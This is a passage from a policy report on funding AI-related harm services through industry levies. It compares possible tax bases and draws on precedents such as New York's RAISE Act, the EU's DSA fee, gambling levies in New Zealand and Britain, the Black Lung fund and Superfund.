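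A levy on the revenue of every company in the supply chain would favour the biggest firms. Suppose a developer sells £10 million of tokens to an app company, which sells £30 million of subscriptions. A 1% levy would cost the two companies £400,000 in total. A developer that ran the same app itself would owe only £300,000, because there would be no sale of tokens to charge. Governments could avoid this by charging only sales to final customers, or by letting the app company deduct what it paid for tokens, as value-added tax does.

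### Six possible measures

Faivre and Cen argue that officials must be able to verify a levy's base, and that the base must suit the levy's purpose. If the purpose is to change behaviour, the base should be the harmful activity, or the nearest measurable substitute, and firms must be able to reduce it. If the purpose is to redistribute money, the base can be profit or revenue, even when neither tracks each harmful act. A harm levy set to recover costs falls somewhere between the two. It needs a steady yield, and each firm's share should bear some relation to the work that firm creates for the service.

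Revenue is the steadiest base. Auditors already check it, and firms have it even when they make a loss. But it is only loosely linked to harm, because a developer may earn most of its money from programmers and very little from the free users who talk to its chatbot at night. Firms can also hide AI revenue inside other products. If a software company adds a chatbot to its £10 office package and raises the price to £12, it will want to count no more than £2 as AI revenue. Faivre and Cen suggest that governments could go by firms' own marketing, so that a company could not advertise a product as AI and then tell the tax office it was something else.

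Profit is a better base for sharing AI's gains than for charging for its harms. If a chatbot sent twice as many people to the crisis line while its owner doubled its spending on computers, the owner might owe less because the spending would reduce its profit. Large companies can also report their profits in countries with lower taxes, or assign shared costs to their AI business. As one remedy, Faivre and Cen discuss requiring companies to put their AI activities into a separate subsidiary. Officials would still have to check the prices the subsidiary paid the rest of the group for computing and staff.

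A levy based on the number of users counts people who use a product for free, which is an advantage when the harm is to consumers. Chicago taxes social media companies this way. But someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a month counts as much as someone who talks to it for five hours a night, and people who reach a model through another company's app may not appear in the developer's count. User numbers are also hard to check. The European Commission relied on estimates from two outside data companies for its fee on online platforms, a method at issue in the General Court's *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025).

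Developers already meter tokens to bill their customers, and longer conversations use more of them, but office work can use far more still. If an automated programming tool uses 50 million tokens in a day and a long night's conversation with an AI companion uses 50,000, a levy of £1 per million tokens would raise £50 from the programming and 5p from the conversation. This would be an odd way to fund a crisis line, though it may suit the bills in Congress that would tax tokens to fund jobs. Models also divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, so a firm could reduce its levy by using larger tokens. Faivre and Cen add that a tax on tokens bought from a developer doesn't cover the training of models and may encourage large customers to run their own models.

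Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is a rough guide to how capable the model is and how much supervision it needs. But it is a poor guide to crisis calls, since the same model might serve a thousand people or a hundred million. Officials mostly have to trust the developer's figures. A developer can also stay just under a threshold, or use less computing in training and more when the model answers questions. Faivre and Cen also warn that a charge on all training could discourage companies from adapting models to their own needs. For example, an app company that retrained a model to respond better to suicidal users would owe more.

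Electricity use is easier to verify because utilities meter it. A charge on it covers both the training and the everyday use of AI, including in data centres that developers own, which a tax on rented computing could miss. But the same data centre may also run bank accounts and online shops, and separating out the AI work is difficult. A company can also avoid the charge by moving its computing abroad. Electricity use is connected to harms such as strain on the local grid, but it has little to do with fraud or mental health.

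The choice of base also matters for small firms, foreign suppliers and open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.

| Base | Small firms | Open-weight models | Foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Owe little, and a threshold can exempt them | Reaches companies that sell services built on the model, but not a developer that gives it away | Can cover their sales to domestic customers |
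| Profit | Owe nothing while they lose money | Raises nothing from a free release | Can report the profit elsewhere |
| Users | A free service with many users and little income could owe more than it earns | Nobody counts people who run a copy at home | Officials need the company's data or outside estimates |
| Tokens | App companies pay through higher prices | Misses tokens that people generate on their own machines | Officials need billing records held abroad |
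| Training compute | A high threshold exempts them | Reaches the developer even if the model is free | Can be a condition of offering the model, but is hard to verify |
| Electricity | Pay through the price of rented computing | Reaches copies running in taxed data centres | Pay nothing if they serve customers from abroad |

Open-weight models leave the largest gap in a levy's coverage. If an offender downloads an image model and makes abuse material on a home computer, the child-protection hotline has a new case, but there is no sale, account or token bill on which to base a levy. Faivre and Cen mention exempting such models from a tax aimed at profit-driven harm. That would protect researchers and volunteers, but other firms or taxpayers would have to cover the hotline's costs.

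For crisis lines, the most workable of the six measures is a firm's revenue from consumer services, counting only sales and advertising in the country that runs the line. A levy on this revenue would undercharge a firm whose popular chatbot is free, so a government might add a small charge per user.

### New York's assessment on frontier developers

New York has already enacted a charge on AI developers. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

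The charge appears in section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The state's Department of Financial Services must assess large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" to cover the cost of administering the Act, through a new office within the department. A company is a large frontier developer if it meets two conditions:

- It has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.
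- It and its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, from any kind of business.

Such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share.

The statute requires "pro rata" shares, meaning shares in proportion, but does not specify in proportion to what. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and two developers qualify, one with revenue of $90 billion and the other with $10 billion. Equal shares would be $5 million each, while shares based on revenue would be $9 million and $1 million. The office could use its rulemaking power to choose the formula.

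The Act counts letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it, so an open-weight developer with enough revenue owes its share even if it gives the model away. An app company that lightly retrains someone else's model seems to fall outside the levy, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power the company itself has used or intends to use. None of the money would go to a crisis line, but these rules make sense for an office concerned with catastrophes, which the Act defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion.

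### The EU's supervisory fee

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, makes the largest services pay for their own supervision. The fee applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has formally designated. The Commission charged them €54.8 million in 2025 to cover its work in 2026, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). When it spends less than it estimated, it deducts the surplus from a later year's bill. The 2025 surplus was €15.7 million, about half of it from lower staff costs than forecast and the rest from lower operating and administrative costs.

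Under the detailed rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission first estimates next year's costs and divides them among the services in proportion to their monthly users, adjusting for any part of the year when a service was not yet subject to the rules. It then caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide profit in the previous financial year, or of its group's profit if it belongs to a group. The other companies cover any shortfall this creates, again in proportion to their users, until the costs are met or they reach their own caps.

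Suppose three companies with equal numbers of users have to cover €45 million, or €15 million each. One made a loss, so its cap is zero. The other two each made a profit of €60 billion, so each has a cap of €30 million. They split the first company's €15 million share and pay €22.5 million each.

The first year was similar. On preliminary figures, Amazon and X would pay nothing towards a bill of €45.2 million because they had reported losses for 2022, while Alphabet and Meta would pay about €31 million between them, according to Bloomberg News' *Amazon, X will likely avoid bill for enforcing EU's content rules* (2023). Meta objected that loss-making companies paid nothing even if they had more users or made more work for regulators, as reported in Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA*. This criticism of the formula seems fair. A profit cap protects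 companies that can't afford to pay, but Amazon, with revenue of $514 billion in 2022, could easily have afforded a few million euros.

ChatGPT now falls under this fee. The Commission designated it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). It was the first AI chatbot on the list, and its reported 159 million monthly users in the EU were more than three times the threshold, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). For the fee, a designation starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, so OpenAI will owe little or nothing for 2026. Its first substantial fee would be due at the end of 2027, with a cap that depends on its group's profits in 2026. If the group reports a loss for that year, OpenAI will pay nothing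 and other companies will pay for ChatGPT's supervision.

The law does not cover every popular chatbot. CyberInsider reported that the Commission treated ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web. Reddit and Roblox count as platforms because they distribute their users' content to the public. A companion app that neither searches the web nor distributes users' content might not have to pay the fee, however many users it has. Yet companion apps are among the products most likely to affect a crisis line.

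### Ofcom's online safety fees

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, recovers the cost of enforcing the Online Safety Act from the companies it regulates, and bases the fees on revenue. A company pays if its qualifying worldwide revenue is £250 million or more, unless its UK-related revenue is below £10 million. The technology secretary approved both figures in DSIT's *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025), a letter to Ofcom, and agreed that the exemption would encourage companies to enter the British market. Ofcom counts only the worldwide revenue from the relevant parts of regulated services, according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025).

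Ofcom charges each company that must pay the same percentage of its qualifying revenue. It calculates that percentage by dividing the costs it has to recover by the companies' combined qualifying revenue. It has indicated a rate of about 0.02% to 0.03%, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*. At that rate, a company with £1 billion of qualifying revenue would owe £200,000 to £300,000, whether or not it made a profit.

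Under these thresholds, a company that earns £240 million, all of it in Britain, owes nothing, while one that earns £250 million worldwide, including £10 million in Britain, owes £50,000 to £75,000. This anomaly is tolerable in a small regulatory fee, but a much larger harm levy with the same thresholds would exempt a company with 24 times the British revenue of one that had to pay.

UK law is less clear than EU law on whether AI chatbots owe these fees. The Online Safety Act mainly covers search services and services where users share content with one another. A chatbot that searches the web or lets people publish the characters they create may well fall into one of those groups, but one that only holds private one-to-one conversations with users fits neither well. A British harm levy could avoid the problem by defining chatbots directly instead of borrowing the Act's categories.

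### Charging a company that makes a loss

The choice between a levy on revenue and a levy on profit matters a great deal when a large developer loses money. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $500 million. A 1% levy on revenue would raise $100 million, while a levy on profit would raise nothing, whatever its rate. If the developer passed none of the cost on to customers, the revenue levy would increase its operating loss to $600 million.

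What a company owes under a levy on profit depends on which profit figure the law uses. Net profit subtracts the cost of a company's debts, and operating profit does not. A developer with an operating profit of $500 million and debt costs of $2 billion would owe a levy on operating profit but nothing on net profit, even though the cost of its debts is unrelated to how many people its products harmed. A developer close to breaking even could also move in and out of profit, so a levy on quarterly profit might pay for counsellors in one quarter but not the next.

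There is a reasonable case for exempting loss-making companies, because a start-up may have no cash to pay a levy, and a charge on revenue could force it to withdraw a useful product. But a large company may lose money because it is spending heavily to grow, and one that can find billions of dollars for new computing can afford to contribute to a crisis line. Governments could protect start-ups by exempting the same initial amount of every company's revenue, which would barely reduce the levy on a company with revenue of $10 billion.

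Revenue figures can also be out of date. Ofcom's fees for 2026/27 depend on revenue in 2024, according to Katten's *Paying the Price of Online Safety*. If a developer's revenue grew from $1 billion to $10 billion over two years, a levy with the same delay would charge it on $1 billion, and slower-growing companies would make up the difference. Governments could collect estimated payments during the year and correct them once the accounts were ready.

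### Thresholds, restructuring and withdrawal

An all-or-nothing threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. If New York divided $20 million equally among five developers, a developer whose revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million, crossing the $500 million threshold, would owe $4 million because of $2 million in extra sales. Faivre and Cen note that small tax changes can produce large reactions at such thresholds, as firms relocate, restructure or reclassify what they do. Charging only the revenue above the threshold would remove the jump, because the developer would pay on only $1 million.

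Revenue thresholds can also exempt harmful products. A company with a few staff can run an app that turns photographs of classmates into fake nudes, and its revenue would be far below £250 million. That company might still create more work for a child-protection hotline than a large company that sells AI to accountants. A levy could use a lower threshold for high-risk products, although the smallest operators may be hard to find, and bans or prosecutions may work better against them.

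All three schemes make it difficult for a company to get below a threshold by splitting in two. New York adds up the revenue of companies under common control, so two sister companies with $400 million each still count as $800 million. The EU looks at the whole group's profit when it applies the cap. Under Ofcom's proposals, a provider had to include revenue that its parent, sister or subsidiary companies received in connection with the service (Bristows, *The Safety Net*, 2025).

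Some gaps remain. A new laboratory could raise $3 billion, train a model above New York's computing threshold and owe nothing because it had few sales. An investor with a minority stake and no control would not count as an affiliate, however rich it was. In the EU, grouping companies can even reduce what the payer owes, since losses elsewhere in the group may offset the profits from a successful chatbot.

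Firms could also leave the market, and the risk depends heavily on whether the levy is charged on worldwide or domestic revenue. Suppose a company earns £1 billion worldwide, including £12 million in Britain. A 0.4% levy on worldwide revenue would be £4 million, a third of its British revenue, and the company might well withdraw. The same rate on British revenue would be £48,000, a small bill compared with the £12 million in sales it would lose by leaving. A worldwide base is acceptable for Ofcom because its rate is so low, but a harm levy that pays for British services should be charged on British revenue.

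If a company withdrew, some of its users would keep using its models. They could disguise their location to reach the official service, or use an open-weight model they had already downloaded. The crisis line would still have to answer their calls, with one fewer company paying for them.

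## Setting the rate

A government can set a levy's rate to recover the cost of services, to match the harm, or to raise as much as the industry can bear. These rules can produce very different bills. In a hypothetical consumer AI market with revenue of £2 billion a year, a levy would need a rate of 0.95% to recover the £19 million cost of the 500 extra patients in the earlier mental health service example.

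To match the harm, the government would also have to count losses outside the service's budget. Suppose each of the 500 patients loses £60,000 in earnings and wellbeing, and another 1,500 people suffer the same loss without seeking help. The total harm is then £139 million, and the rate is about 7%. If ministers instead based the rate on what the industry could afford, they might look at profit margins, decide that companies could pay 3% without closing or leaving the country, and collect £60 million.

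The rate of a cost-recovery levy depends on how much help a government chooses to provide. In 2018, according to figures from Britain's Gambling Commission, Britain spent £19 on research, education and treatment for each problem gambler, while New Zealand spent £413. If levies had recovered those costs, British operators would have paid about a twentieth as much per problem gambler as operators in New Zealand, even if the harm to each gambler was the same.

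A levy set to match the harm can raise far more than the services need. In the example, it would raise £139 million to cover £19 million of extra work. Some of the difference could pay for finding the 1,500 people who have not asked for help, but the rest would have to go on compensation or into the general budget. The total also depends heavily on how economists value suffering. A levy based on what the industry can afford avoids having to value suffering because it ignores harm, so a profitable company selling AI to accountants would owe more than a struggling maker of companion apps.

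Cost recovery is the best starting point for setting a harm levy, because the money is meant for services and their managers can report what they spend. Ministers can then use an estimate of the total harm as a ceiling, and consider the industry's finances when deciding how quickly to phase the levy in.

### New Zealand's formula

New Zealand has charged gambling operators a problem gambling levy since 2004. It recovers the cost of a national strategy that includes treatment, prevention, research and evaluation. The law divides the bill between sectors of the industry with a formula, which appears in the Gambling Commission's *Sections 317-324 Gambling Act 2003*. (New Zealand's Gambling Commission, which advises ministers on the levy, is unrelated to the British regulator of the same name.)

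Levy rate = ({[(A × W1) + (B × W2)] × C} ± R) ÷ D

- A is the sector's share of spending by gamblers, meaning what they stake minus what they win.
- B is its share of the people who seek help from gambling services.
- W1 and W2 are the weights on those two shares, and must add up to 1.
- C is the amount the strategy needs for the whole period, usually three years.
- R corrects for what the sector overpaid or underpaid in earlier periods.
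- D is the sector's forecast spending over the period.

The New Zealand Government's *Gambling (Problem Gambling Levy) Regulations 2025* (2025) currently give a weight of 0.3 to spending and 0.7 to people seeking help. Gaming machines outside casinos, most of them in pubs and clubs, account for 37.1% of spending and 54.3% of people seeking help. Their share of the cost is therefore (0.371 × 0.3) + (0.543 × 0.7), or about 49%. The strategy costs NZ$81.4 million over three years, so their share is about NZ$40 million, and a correction of roughly NZ$1.3 million for earlier underpayment raises it to NZ$41.3 million. Officials expect gamblers to lose NZ$3.33 billion on these machines over the three years. Dividing NZ$41.3 million by those losses gives a levy rate of 1.24%.

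The Ministry of Health's *Strategy to Prevent and Minimise Gambling Harm 2025/26 to 2027/28* (2025) has the figures for all four sectors.

| Sector | Share of spending | Share of people seeking help | Expected payment over three years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming machines outside casinos | 37.1% | 54.3% | NZ$41.3m | 1.24% |
| Casinos | 21.2% | 20.4% | NZ$17.5m | 0.89% |
| TAB NZ (racing and sports betting) | 13.3% | 10.2% | NZ$8.9m | 0.74% |
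| Lotto NZ (the state lottery) | 28.4% | 15.0% | NZ$16.0m | 0.69% |

Lotto NZ has the lowest rate but pays almost as much as the casinos, because people spend so much on its tickets. A sector with high sales and few people seeking help can pay a large share of the total levy at a low rate.

Online casinos became the fifth sector under the levy in 2026, when the Parliament of New Zealand's *Online Casino Gambling Act 2026* (2026) set up licences for them and put their rate at 1.24%, the same as for machines in pubs. Operators also owe a gambling duty of 16% from January 2027, and a levy of 3.5% to the department that regulates them, according to *Licence to operate*, by the law firm MinterEllison. If all three charges applied to the same NZ$100 of profit, an online casino would owe NZ$20.74, of which only NZ$1.24 would be for harm services.

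### The argument over the weights

The law gives almost no guidance on the weights. The Ministry of Health and Department of Internal Affairs' *Stage 2 Cost Recovery Impact Statement* calls the choice a matter of judgment and says "there is no scientifically 'correct' answer". Until 2019, ministers gave spending a weight of 10% and people seeking help a weight of 90%. Since then, they have used 30% and 70%.

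When the ministry consulted on the current rates, each part of the industry favoured weights that would reduce its own bill. Operators of pub and club machines wanted 50/50, because their share of spending is much smaller than their share of people seeking help. Lotto NZ, whose share of spending is the larger of the two, argued for 10/90. On the budget proposed at the time, moving from 30/70 to 5/95 would have raised the machine operators' bill from NZ$46.3 million to NZ$50.3 million and cut Lotto NZ's from NZ$17.8 million to NZ$14.8 million. The choice of weights made little difference to the casinos, whose two shares are nearly equal.

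Both sides also had arguments beyond self-interest. Lotto NZ said that people who seek help are the best available evidence of harm, and that weighting spending heavily would make popular, fairly harmless products pay for damage done by others. But people who seek help are mostly those in serious trouble. Officials estimate that nearly half of all gambling harm comes from low-risk gambling, and about 35% of the budget goes on prevention and early intervention. Officials also warned that giving too much weight to the number of people seeking help could discourage venues from identifying problem gamblers and urging them to get treatment, because every referral would add to the sector's bill.

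The Gambling Commission's *Report on the Proposed Problem Gambling Levy* (2025) recommended weights of 35/65, partly because the number of people seeking help had fallen by about 45% in a decade. This is a weak reason to change the weights, because the formula uses each sector's share of those people, and the machines' share had stayed between 53% and 57% since 2015/16 while the total fell. The commission's better argument was that online gambling was growing and adding to the services' work, but its operators were not yet paying the levy. The proposal would have saved the machine operators only NZ$660,000 over three years, and ministers kept the weights at 30/70.

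The commission had a more serious dispute with the ministry over the total sum. The ministry wanted NZ$91.8 million for the three years, 20.6% more than before. Gamblers' annual losses had risen from NZ$2.1 billion to NZ$2.8 billion in ten years, but only 3,615 people a year were seeking help for gambling in the levied sectors, down from 6,525. The commission refused to support the increase because it had seen no evidence that the strategy reduced harm. David Rees of Synergia, the consultancy that advised the commission, said they did not know whether the sum was enough or too much.

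Fewer people seeking help could mean less harm, or that services were failing to reach those who needed them. The Ministry of Health says that fewer people use the services than the known level of harm would suggest. Ministers settled on NZ$81.4 million, which was the previous budget plus NZ$5.2 million that the ministry expected to have left over, and ordered an evaluation of the whole strategy. After more than 20 years, New Zealand still has little idea whether the total is right, although it can explain exactly how it divides the cost. An AI levy should pay for evaluation from its first year.

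### The same formula for AI

Suppose a government has to raise £19 million a year from the invented £2 billion market. Companion apps earn 5% of the revenue (£100 million) but account for 40% of the cases. General assistants earn the other £1.9 billion and account for the other 60%. Nobody has overpaid or underpaid before, so R is zero.

With New Zealand's weights, the companion apps' share of the levy is (0.05 × 0.3) + (0.40 × 0.7) = 0.295. They owe £5.6 million, or 5.6% of their revenue. The general assistants owe the remaining £13.4 million, or 0.7% of their revenue.

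| Weight on revenue / cases | Companion apps pay | Their rate | General assistants pay | Their rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 1 | £7.6m | 7.6% | £11.4m | 0.6% |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | £5.6m | 5.6% | £13.4m | 0.7% |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | £2.9m | 2.9% | £16.1m | 0.8% |
| 1 / 0 | £0.95m | 0.95% | £18.05m | 0.95% |

Reversing the weights from 0.3/0.7 to 0.7/0.3 nearly halves the companion apps' rate and barely changes the general assistants' rate. On a £10 subscription, a companion app would owe 29p instead of 56p. The app's owner would therefore have a strong reason to lobby over the weights, while a company with a general assistant might not bother.

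Such a large gap between the rates would also lead to arguments about definitions. Many general assistants can play a character or act as a friend, and a company would save a lot of money by calling its product an assistant. The government could instead divide each company's revenue according to how customers use the product. If people spent 20% of their time with an assistant on companionship, a fifth of its revenue would be subject to the 5.6% rate. Officials would need usage records to check these shares.

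Case figures would be harder to get for AI than for gambling. New Zealand's gambling services record which kind of gambling caused a client's problem, and the client usually knows. A crisis line can't ask a suicidal caller which chatbots they use. It could ask a sample of callers later, with their consent, but a small sample would give only a rough estimate. If researchers classified 100 cases and found that 40 involved companion apps, the true share could easily be from 30% to 50%. The correct rate for companion apps would then be between 4.3% and 6.9%. The figures should also include only cases that AI caused, which requires estimating the attributable fraction for each type of product.

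Even with perfect figures, careful and reckless companion-app firms would pay the same 5.6% under the formula, unless the government also varied the rate by each firm's conduct.

### Britain's rates

Britain's gambling levy, which began in April 2025, has fixed rates instead of a formula. Most operators pay a percentage of the previous year's gross gambling yield, which is roughly what customers stake minus what they win. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* lists the rates.

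| Activity | Rate |
|---|---|
| Online gambling, gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Racecourse bookmakers, bingo halls, adult gaming centres | 0.2% |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting, technical licences for machines | 0.1% |

Charity and local authority lotteries pay 0.1% of what they keep after prizes and good causes. The National Lottery is exempt, and an operator that would owe less than £10 pays nothing.

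The UK government said it varied the rates because sectors differ in their association with harm and in their fixed costs. A betting shop has to pay rent and staff, for example, while an online bookmaker can take more bets without opening another shop. These reasons can conflict. A gambling venue that causes a lot of harm but is expensive to run could get a low rate, and other operators would have to cover its share. AI developers could also argue for a discount because they spend so much on computing, although that spending doesn't reduce the number of crisis calls.

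New Zealand charges its highest levy rate on gambling machines in pubs and clubs, because so many people seeking help have played them. In Britain, by contrast, adult gaming centres, which are high-street arcades of gambling machines, pay 0.2%. The British rate may not be wrong, since the two countries have different machines and gambling habits, but Britain could have tested it by using a formula that counted people seeking help.

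Britain also set the total differently. Its Gambling Commission had suggested that the government consider what each service needed instead of choosing "a potentially arbitrary target". Some respondents to the consultation on the levy also asked for more evidence of how much funding was needed. The Department for Culture, Media & Sport's *Government response to the consultation* (2024) explains that the rates first proposed would have raised about £84 million a year, and that ministers increased them slightly to raise £90 million to £100 million.

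In its first year the gambling levy raised just under £120 million, at least a fifth more than expected. About 83% came from companies with online licences, according to the minister Ian Murray's parliamentary answer *Gambling* (2025). These companies therefore paid roughly £100 million, as much as the government had hoped to raise from the whole industry.

Payments for the second year were due by 1 October 2026, but the government does not appear to have published the total by early December. *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that yield from online casinos rose by 14.8% to £5.7 billion in 2025/26, while yield from online betting fell by 6.6%. At the levy's 1.1% rate, the casinos' growth would add about £8 million to the total and the fall in betting would offset some of that, regardless of how many people needed treatment.

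The levy is also far below what the industry can bear. In April 2026 the government raised its duty on online gaming from 21% to 40% of operators' profits from players. Receipts in July were £590 million, more than double those of a year earlier (Tupikova, 2026, *Remote Gaming Duty Receipts Doubled to £590m in July*), and almost five times what the levy raised in its whole first year. It is too early to know whether companies will close or lose customers to unlicensed sites. But if online casinos can afford this increase in general tax, it is hard to argue that they can't afford a 2% levy.

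### When the rate is too low

The US Black Lung Disability Trust Fund shows what can happen when a levy raises too little for too long. Coal dust scars miners' lungs, often over decades. The fund pays disabled miners' benefits and medical costs when no mining company is able or liable to pay. Its main income is a federal tax on coal of $1.10 a ton from underground mines and 55 cents a ton from surface mines, capped at 4.4% of the price.

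The tax began in 1978 at less than half those rates, and it did not cover the fund's early costs. The fund borrowed from the Treasury and then had to borrow more to pay the interest. Congress raised the rates twice in the 1980s, but the debt kept growing, and in 2008 Congress wrote off about $6.5 billion of it. By the end of the 2010s the fund again owed more than $4 billion.

Much of the growth is interest. If a fund falls $100 million short every year and borrows at 4%, it owes about $3 billion after 20 years, and almost $1 billion of that is interest. By then the debt is too large for the industry to repay, although the shortfall would have been easy to fix in the first year.

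The tax base also shrank. American coal production fell by about half between 2008 and 2023, but miners who had breathed the dust years earlier still needed care. Several large mining companies went bankrupt, and GAO, Congress's auditor, estimated that three of those bankruptcies had moved $865 million of benefit costs to the fund. Inflation reduced the value of the tax. The top rate has been $1.10 since 1986, while consumer prices have roughly tripled.

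Congress made things worse by letting the rates fall by about 55% at the start of 2019, as the law had scheduled. In 2018, GAO had projected that the debt could pass $15 billion by 2050. Congress restored the higher rates for 2020 and 2021, let them lapse again, and finally made them permanent in August 2022. Each cut saved companies money immediately and added to a debt that few voters had heard of.

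A fixed charge per unit could become too high for AI if prices fall. If a million tokens cost £1 and the levy is 1p, the rate is 1%. If the price then falls to 10p, the same 1p is a rate of 10%, even though nobody decided to raise it. A levy set as a percentage of revenue avoids this problem, but it would still raise less money if the industry shrank before its harms did.

### Reviews and reserves

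New Zealand must reset its levy at least every three years, while Britain expects its first formal review by 2030. Either interval could be too long for a levy on AI. Suppose a government fixed the rate at 0.95% and raised £19 million in the first year. If the industry's revenue then doubled every year, the levy would raise £152 million in the fourth. Services would struggle to hire good staff that fast, and companies could fairly object if the number of cases had grown much less.

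New Zealand's formula accounts for growth by using forecast spending and adjusting for past payments, but both methods work best in a stable industry. If companion apps earned £150 million instead of the expected £100 million, a rate of 5.6% would raise £8.4 million, which is £2.8 million too much. A lower rate in the next period would return the excess to the sector, but new companies would share in the refund and any that had closed would get nothing. Annual resets would keep these errors small, and a cap on yearly changes to the rate would let companies plan.

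New products can also appear between reviews. New Zealand's health ministry may reopen the levy early if gambling changes significantly, but extending the levy to a new kind of operator took much longer. The Gambling Commission's *Problem gambling levy report 2022* (2022) urged the government to include online gambling, and Parliament did not pass the law until April 2026. In the meantime, pubs, casinos, bookmakers and the lottery paid for treating people who gambled on foreign websites. An AI law could shorten the delay by letting ministers add a type of product through regulations, with a provisional rate until there were enough cases to base a rate on.

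A levy needs a reserve when the harm comes after the revenue, as with the coal fund, because frequent reviews do not solve that problem. In the invented example below, an AI industry booms and then shrinks, and the cost of services peaks a year after revenue does. The calculation leaves out interest.

| Year | Industry revenue | Cost of services | Raised by a steady 1% levy | Reserve at end of year | Rate needed without a reserve |
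|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2bn | £10m | £20m | £10m | 0.5% |
| 2 | £4bn | £20m | £40m | £30m | 0.5% |
| 3 | £6bn | £40m | £60m | £50m | 0.7% |
| 4 | £4bn | £60m | £40m | £30m | 1.5% |
| 5 | £2bn | £50m | £20m | £0 | 2.5% |

A steady levy of 1% would cover all the costs. If the government instead set the levy each year to cover only that year's costs, the rate would rise from 0.5% to 2.5% as the industry shrank, and the surviving companies would pay for harm that others had done during the boom. They would then press for a cut, as coal companies did, or the government would have to borrow.

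New Zealand's formula would not build up this reserve, because it treats any surplus as an overpayment and returns it through lower rates. That is reasonable when most treatment costs arise soon after the gambling. To save for later harm, the law would have to include the expected future cost of today's AI use in the funding requirement, much as an insurer sets money aside for claims not yet made.

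In practice, nobody could choose the 1% so accurately, because that would require knowing five years of revenue and costs in advance. A reserve worth about one year's spending would protect counsellors' jobs if a large company failed or revenue suddenly dropped. A larger reserve is harder to justify without evidence that a harm takes years to appear. Researchers might find such a delay among children who grow up with companion apps, but voice-cloning fraud harms people within days.

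## Combining a levy with liability: Superfund and compensation funds

A levy on a whole industry charges careful firms along with careless ones, while a lawsuit recovers nothing if the firm responsible is unknown or bankrupt. Superfund, the 1980 US law on cleaning up polluted land, combines the two approaches by making identifiable polluters pay for their own sites and using taxes on industry to help pay for the rest.

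Under Superfund, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order a responsible company to clean up a site, or do the work itself and send the company the bill. Responsible companies include the site's owners, the firms whose waste ended up there and the hauliers who chose the site. Their liability is strict, so a company owes the money even if it took reasonable care. It is also retroactive, so it covers waste dumped legally decades before the law existed. And it is usually joint and several, so the EPA can collect the whole cost from any one responsible company. Suppose a clean-up costs $30 million and two of the three companies that used the dump have gone bankrupt. The third may owe all $30 million even if it sent only a tenth of the waste, unless it can show that its part of the damage is separate.

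The list of hazardous substances can also grow. According to the law blog Gravel2Gavel, a federal appeals court in August 2026 upheld the EPA's decision to add PFOA and PFOS, two industrial chemicals that barely break down in nature. A company that dumped them in the 1970s can now be held liable for it.

The industry taxes are meant to cover the orphan share, the part of the bill for which officials can find no solvent company. The original three taxes, on oil, chemicals and corporate income, provided most of the fund's receipts until 1995 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Refiners and importers paid 9.7 cents a barrel on oil, and chemical companies paid between 22 cents and $4.87 a ton on certain raw materials. Large companies also paid 0.12% of their income above $2 million. They owed this last tax whether or not they had anything to do with hazardous substances (Congressional Research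 Service, 2021).

None of these taxes rewards a company for disposing of its waste carefully. Suppose two companies each make and use 10,000 tons of benzene a year. At today's rate of $9.74 a ton, each owes $97,400, even if one spends $2 million a year treating its waste and the other dumps it in a pit. A tax on waste would have rewarded care, but it would also have given companies a reason to hide what they dumped, and feedstocks are much easier to count than waste.

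Liability creates the incentive that the tax lacks, because the company with the pit may one day owe $30 million. But it does so only if the company expects the EPA to find the pit before the company runs out of money. An AI levy based on revenue would also need to be combined with liability to create that kind of incentive.

### What happened when the taxes lapsed

Congress let all three taxes expire at the end of 1995. The programme drew on the fund's reserves until 2003, and after that general taxation covered most of its costs. GAO found that Congress's annual funding for Superfund fell from about $2 billion in 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013, after adjusting for inflation. Over the same period, the annual number of sites where workers completed construction work for the clean-up fell by about 84%.

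The lapse doesn't explain all of that fall. Many of the remaining sites were larger and harder to clean, and Congress could have replaced the lost money. Responsible companies also remained liable for their own sites. People living near orphan sites probably lost the most, because those sites depended on public funds.

The chemical taxes returned in July 2022 at twice their old rates and run until the end of 2031. The oil tax returned in January 2023, but the tax on corporate income did not come back. The oil tax is now 18 cents a barrel and has no expiry date, according to KPMG's *“Oil spill tax” imposed under section 4611 expired on December 31, 2025* (2026), but Congress could still repeal it. Republicans in both chambers reintroduced bills to do so in February 2026, as Borst (2026) reported in *Republicans revive quest to repeal Superfund oil tax*.

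The EPA expected the new chemical taxes to raise almost $1.7 billion in fiscal year 2024, but they raised only $472.8 million, or about 28% of that, according to E&E News' *Superfund tax shortfall*. Budget documents in OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund* show that the oil and chemical taxes together raised $1.61 billion in fiscal year 2025, which was still less than the 2024 forecast for chemicals alone. Quarterly receipts in fiscal year 2025 ranged from $339 million to $484 million.

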